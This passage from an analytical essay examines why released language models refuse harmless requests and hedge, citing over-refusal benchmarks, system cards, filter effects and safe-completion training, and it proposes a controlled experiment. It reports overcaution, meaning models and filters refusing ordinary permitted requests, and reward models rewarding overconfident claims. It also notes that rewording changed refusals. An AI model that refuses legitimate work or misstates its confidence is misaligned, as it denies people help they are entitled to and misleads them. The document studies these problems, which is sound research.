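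Emotional prompts changed the results, but not always as they do in people. In human experiments, sadness tends to reduce ambiguity aversion. Prompting the model to feel sad slightly increased its ambiguity aversion, while adding a pattern for sadness to its internal activity reduced it, especially for large prizes. When the odds were known, even a mild prompt to feel fear stopped the model from gambling altogether.

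Tak and colleagues tested a released model without training it on a worst-case objective, and their result shows why a baseline is needed. A developer who found strong ambiguity aversion after robust training might credit the objective when the model was already ambiguity-averse. The test also can't show an increase if the model already picks the known odds nearly every time. A sensible comparison would give one copy of a model robust training and another copy ordinary training, then measure the lowest known chance of winning that each would accept in place of the unknown bet.

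Research on people gives another reason not to infer a worst-case (maxmin) rule from Ellsberg-like choices. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2022), in *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion*, designed a close variant of Ellsberg's experiment in which none of the classical models of ambiguity aversion could account for such choices. Their subjects still chose much as Ellsberg's did. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, found that people's choices fit expected utility as well when the odds were unknown as when they were known, with large differences between individuals. If a preference for known odds is weak evidence of a maxmin rule in people, it is even weaker evidence in a language model, which could have learned the preference from text that people wrote.

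## What makes released models refuse and hedge?

Released models sometimes refuse harmless requests or bury plain answers under warnings. Researchers have traced this behaviour to ordinary causes, all of which can arise under an objective that simply averages over outcomes. A model trained for the worst case might behave in much the same way. Outsiders don't need to assume a worst-case term to explain the behaviour, though they can't rule one out because developers rarely publish their full objectives.

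### How often do models refuse harmless requests?

*OR-Bench* (2024) uses the common definition of over-refusal as refusing to help "even when a safe and plausible answer is possible". An older benchmark, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about Harry Potter's criminal history, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench generates these safe prompts automatically and in much larger numbers. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) added multi-turn conversations, in which a model may follow the early instructions and then refuse a harmless later one.

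In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, most of them fairly small and old by now. The table gives some of their OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
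| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two columns was −0.03. If a single general fear of doing harm caused the refusals, the models that refuse most should also be the hardest to misuse, but they aren't.

Newer commercial models refuse very few of these prompts. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 7,664 prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models and found the classic over-refusal benchmarks close to saturated. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports tests on the company's own prompts in seven languages. The first two columns show results for the model alone, and the next two show results for the claude.ai website, which adds standing instructions about safety.

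| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests handled safely | Refused on claude.ai | Handled safely on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 94.67% | 0.34% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 96.94% | 0.59% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 96.34% | 0.47% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 96.67% | 1.54% | 99.20% |

The website's instructions raised both rates for every model, although the weights stayed the same.

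These tests left out the filters that Anthropic runs alongside its models, which can matter far more than the training. *GlobeBench* (2026), which tests how well models can simulate an environment in text, recorded refusals from Fable 5.1 on 41 per cent of its items. In 661 of those 668 cases, the refusal notice cited restrictions on cyber content. Opus 5.5 had almost the same rate for the same reason. GlobeBench wasn't designed to measure over-refusal, so Anthropic may have meant to block some of these items. Still, a filter can make a model that refuses none of Anthropic's harmless prompts look extremely evasive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong filters and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. If Fable refuses a biology question that Mythos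 answers, the cause can't be a value the model acquired in training.

Refusal rates also vary widely by subject. When *RefusalBench* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 12 harmless biology prompts five times each, the model refused 92 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 42 per cent. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek R1 refused less than 1 per cent of the whole set, which included riskier prompts.

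The method used to count refusals adds some uncertainty. Many researchers search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that", but *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) warns that a drop in stock openings can overstate the drop in actual refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that a safety classifier can't replace this search, because it correctly labels an unnecessary refusal as safe and so misses it. Al Hasan and Biswas used two language models as judges, which agreed well about over-refusal but much less about harmful answers.

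### Training data that reward refusal

The simplest cause is that developers train models to refuse. They label each prompt as acceptable or not and reward the model for complying or refusing accordingly. A model that learns this distinction imperfectly will refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones, and training it to refuse more harmful requests tends to make it refuse more harmless ones too. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) compared several safety-training methods on 500 harmless queries and a set of harmful ones. One method, R2D, refused most of the harmful requests but often refused many more harmless ones too. Another, SafeChain, refused fewer harmless requests but gave little protection. Anthropic reports a similar tradeoff in coding tests, where Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious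 cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

With other data, preference training has the opposite effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) applied plain DPO to two versions of a model, using comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between chatbot answers. One version had finished pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. DPO lowered their refusal rates on harmful prompts by 9.1 and 6.8 percentage points, respectively. People who vote on everyday chat seldom reward a refusal, so the models learned from an averaging objective to refuse less, even when refusing was right.

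### Refusing on average

Unequal penalties are enough to produce refusals even when the developer knows the odds exactly. Suppose that answering a legitimate request is worth 1 point, refusing is worth 0, and helping someone who misuses the answer costs L points. If a share p of the people who send a request will misuse the answer, answering is worth on average

(1 − p) − p · L

The best policy refuses whenever p is above 1/(1 + L). With L = 1, it refuses if more than half of the senders are misusers. With L = 100, it refuses if more than about 1 per cent are, and at that threshold it turns away 100 legitimate users for every misuser it stops. By the definitions used here, the policy is neither cautious nor pessimistic, because it gives up no expected value and uses the correct probability of misuse, though the legitimate users it turns away would reasonably call it evasive.

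Ambiguity aversion can lead to the same refusal. With L still at 100 and p at 0.8 per cent, answering is worth 0.19, so the averaging policy is to answer. If the developer knows only that p lies between 0.4 and 1.2 per cent, answering is worth −0.21 in the worst case, and the maxmin rule leads to refusal. A developer who knew that p was 0.8 per cent and set L to 200 would also refuse, so nobody can tell from the refusal alone whether ambiguity aversion or a higher L caused it.

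According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology queries and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but did it because misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It later rewrote the filter's rules to specify in detail which harmless uses were exempt and retrained the filter, which cut these diversions by about 85 per cent.

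A better filter can do this even if the penalty, L, stays at 1,000. If the filter can only identify biology questions, and 1 in 500 of those leads to misuse, answering is worth −1.0 and it should block them all. If it can also identify questions about lab results, and only 1 in 10,000 of those leads to misuse, answering them is worth 0.9. Anthropic was probably also unsure of the odds. It still blocks some requests that are very likely harmless as a safety margin, which either a high penalty or ambiguity aversion could justify. In either case, the company held that attitude and its filter applied it.

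A developer can also set a limit on harm instead of a penalty. Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, maximises helpfulness while keeping harm within a set limit. Suppose that of every 1,000 requests, 900 look ordinary and 100 look suspicious, and that answering leads to misuse for 1 in 1,000 of the ordinary requests and 1 in 20 of the suspicious ones. If the limit is two expected misuses, the best policy answers all the ordinary requests and 22 of the suspicious ones. If the limit is half a misuse, it refuses every suspicious request and 400 ordinary ones.

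The ceiling implies a penalty L on harm, just as the radius of a KL ball implies a θ. A ceiling of two corresponds to L = 19, the value at which answering a suspicious request is just worthwhile. A developer who lowers the ceiling from two to one half raises L to 999, and so penalizes harm about 50 times as heavily, perhaps without noticing.

### Surface cues

Many refusals depend on wording that has no bearing on whether a request is dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an everyday programming question. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) cites several analyses that blame over-refusal on excessive attention to particular harmful words. Harmless words can also trigger refusals. In Al Hasan and Biswas's tests, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to someone who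 wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory. In *RefusalBench*, one change to the prompts' framing raised the refusal rate of Amazon's Nova Pro from 0.6 to 87 per cent.

A model's refusal of a gamble can have the same shallow origin, even though it looks like the clearest sign of risk aversion. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* excluded Claude Opus 5.5 from its analysis because the model's safety filter blocked so many of the questions. On one task, the filter blocked 89 per cent of calls when the gamble came first and 1 per cent when the sure option came first, although the order changes neither the risk nor the ambiguity. The gambles' expected value and spread didn't explain the pattern either, and the two older Claude models in the study refused nothing.

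Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The refusals disappeared in 263 cases. Besides wording, these models were responding at least partly to what an answer would let someone do, which is a sensible basis for refusing.

### Raters dislike hedging

Ordinary preference training mostly discourages hedging about facts, so hedging has a different history from refusal. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how a reward model scored different ways of phrasing an answer. Plain statements averaged 4.03, those with expressions of certainty 0.82, and those with expressions of doubt −1.86. Human raters also disliked expressions of doubt, but they didn't particularly favor expressions of certainty. After RLHF, models used more expressions of certainty than of doubt, whereas the base and instruction-tuned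 versions did the reverse.

Reward models are still biased against hedging. A good reward model should prefer a correct answer to a wrong one however each is phrased, and a hedged wrong answer to a confident wrong one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that every reward model it tested significantly preferred the confident wrong answer to the hedged one. When the correct answer contained a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average.

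A model can therefore warn too often about safety and too rarely about its own ignorance. Safety training may reward safety warnings, while raters comparing everyday answers penalise admissions of ignorance.

Calibration is separate from hedging. A model is calibrated if answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence are right about 70 per cent of the time. It can be well calibrated without hedging at all, and hedging in every sentence doesn't make it calibrated. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers and found that reward models favoured the higher score, whether or not people had preferred the answer. A policy trained on such rewards earns more by claiming high confidence in every answer. This is the opposite of pessimism, because it understates the chance of being wrong.

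Declining to answer a factual question follows the same arithmetic as refusing a risky one. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses w and abstaining earns 0, a model should answer when its chance of being right is above w/(1 + w). With no penalty for errors, it should always guess, and with w = 3, it should answer only when that chance is above 75 per cent. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without reference material, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. Its overall score is about the same, so the change is mostly that it guesses more often.

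Robust training could make a model hedge more than plain DPO would. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer a plain answer to the same answer with a hedge, the reference policy hedges half the time, and β is 1. Plain DPO reduces hedging to 40 per cent, while KLDPO with θ = 1 reduces it only to 45 per cent, according to the KLDPO shrinkage formula. The robust model hedges more because it has learned less of the raters' dislike of hedging, not because it is less certain about the facts.

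### Safe completions

If refusals come from rewarding refusal, changing the reward should reduce them. OpenAI tried this with GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) report that refusal training had made the earlier model o3's refusals depend on the user's apparent intent. o3 gave full details on the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a firework compound when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the same question began "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

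The new method first trains the model on examples of three kinds of reply: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational details, and a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then scores each reply for helpfulness h and safety s, both between 0 and 1, and uses the product:

reward = h · s

Suppose a full answer to a borderline question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, a high-level answer scores 0.6 and 1, and a bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives rewards of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, so the high-level answer is rewarded most. Multiplying also limits how much harm can count, because the worst possible reward is 0, only 0.1 below that of the bare refusal and far less than a penalty of 100 to 1 would impose. If the model could only answer fully or refuse, and the full answer were either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, answering would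 have the higher average reward until the chance of it being unsafe reached 90 per cent. With the high-level answer available, that threshold falls to 40 per cent, so the method depends on the middle option being good.

Yuan and colleagues compared a safe-completion model with a refusal-trained model that was otherwise trained the same way, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion model was safer on borderline prompts and about equally safe on the rest, except that it failed slightly more often on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Among replies graded safe, its replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, on which a bare refusal gets the lowest score. Its safe replies to harmless and borderline prompts scored slightly higher. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, judged 90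 per cent of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53 per cent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 per cent.

A model that refuses less may still answer more vaguely. A high-level answer is evasive if the user had a good reason to want the details, but a benchmark that counts refusals won't detect it. The small gain in helpfulness on harmless prompts suggests this didn't happen much there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model refuses fewer harmless requests and adds fewer excessive caveats than its predecessors, while handling harmful requests more safely. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse more readily when the company has flagged a user as potentially high-risk.

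Other developers have moved in the same direction. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that trains models to give explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals. Yuan and colleagues note that Anthropic had already reported training Claude 3.7 Sonnet to prefer the more helpful replies among those that complied with its policies. But partial help has its own risks. When Fable 5.1 handled harmful requests less safely than Opus 5, it was often because it refused the explicit request but then gave closely related practical details. In one case it declined to name an injection dose, then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's graders marked many such replies as failures even though the replies discouraged drug use.

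### A comparison that would isolate the effect

No published study appears to have compared how often a robust-trained model and a matched ordinary one refuse or hedge. Many robust training methods could be tested this way. For example, *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) gives a version of DPO that trains for the worst mix of prompts within a set total-variation distance of the training mix. A suitable experiment would resemble OpenAI's controlled pair, except that the two models would differ in whether their training was robust.

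A developer would need at least three copies of the same starting model, trained on the same comparisons. One would be trained with plain DPO, one with KLDPO, and the third with plain DPO with β raised until its KL divergence from the starting model matches the KLDPO copy's, as suggested earlier for KLDPO's benchmark scores. The developer would also need to repeat the experiment from an evasive and a blunt starting model, because the pull towards the reference policy favours evasion in the first and bluntness in the second. To test training against a worst case over rewards, the developer would use the matched pair described earlier, trained on average and effective rewards with several baselines.

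The experimenter should test the models without filters or safety instructions, and measure at least four things:

- refusals of harmless requests, counting partial refusals separately
- unsafe answers to harmful requests
- hedges on factual questions that have a clear answer
- calibration, from stated probabilities

*DOG-DPO* (2026) uses XSTest in a similar way, to check that a safer model isn't just refusing everything. But XSTest's 250 safe prompts are too few to detect small effects. If the ordinary copy refused 5 per cent and the robust copy 7 per cent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2 percentage points, treating the two sets of answers as independent. Detecting that gap reliably would take roughly 2,200 prompts per model, as well as several training runs of each kind. The prompts should be new, because current models already handle nearly all the old ones correctly.

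If the robust copy refused more than the plain one but no more than the copy matched for distance, its evasiveness would come from staying close to the starting model. If it refused more than both, whichever model it started from, the worst-case weighting would be responsible. Even that result wouldn't show that the model is averse to ambiguity. To test for that, the experimenter could tell each model in one version that exactly 8 in 1,000 of a service's users misuse its answers, and in another that between 4 and 12 in 1,000 do. A model that weighs average harm should refuse equally often in both versions, however heavily it penalises harm. An ambiguity-averse model should refuse more often when given the range.
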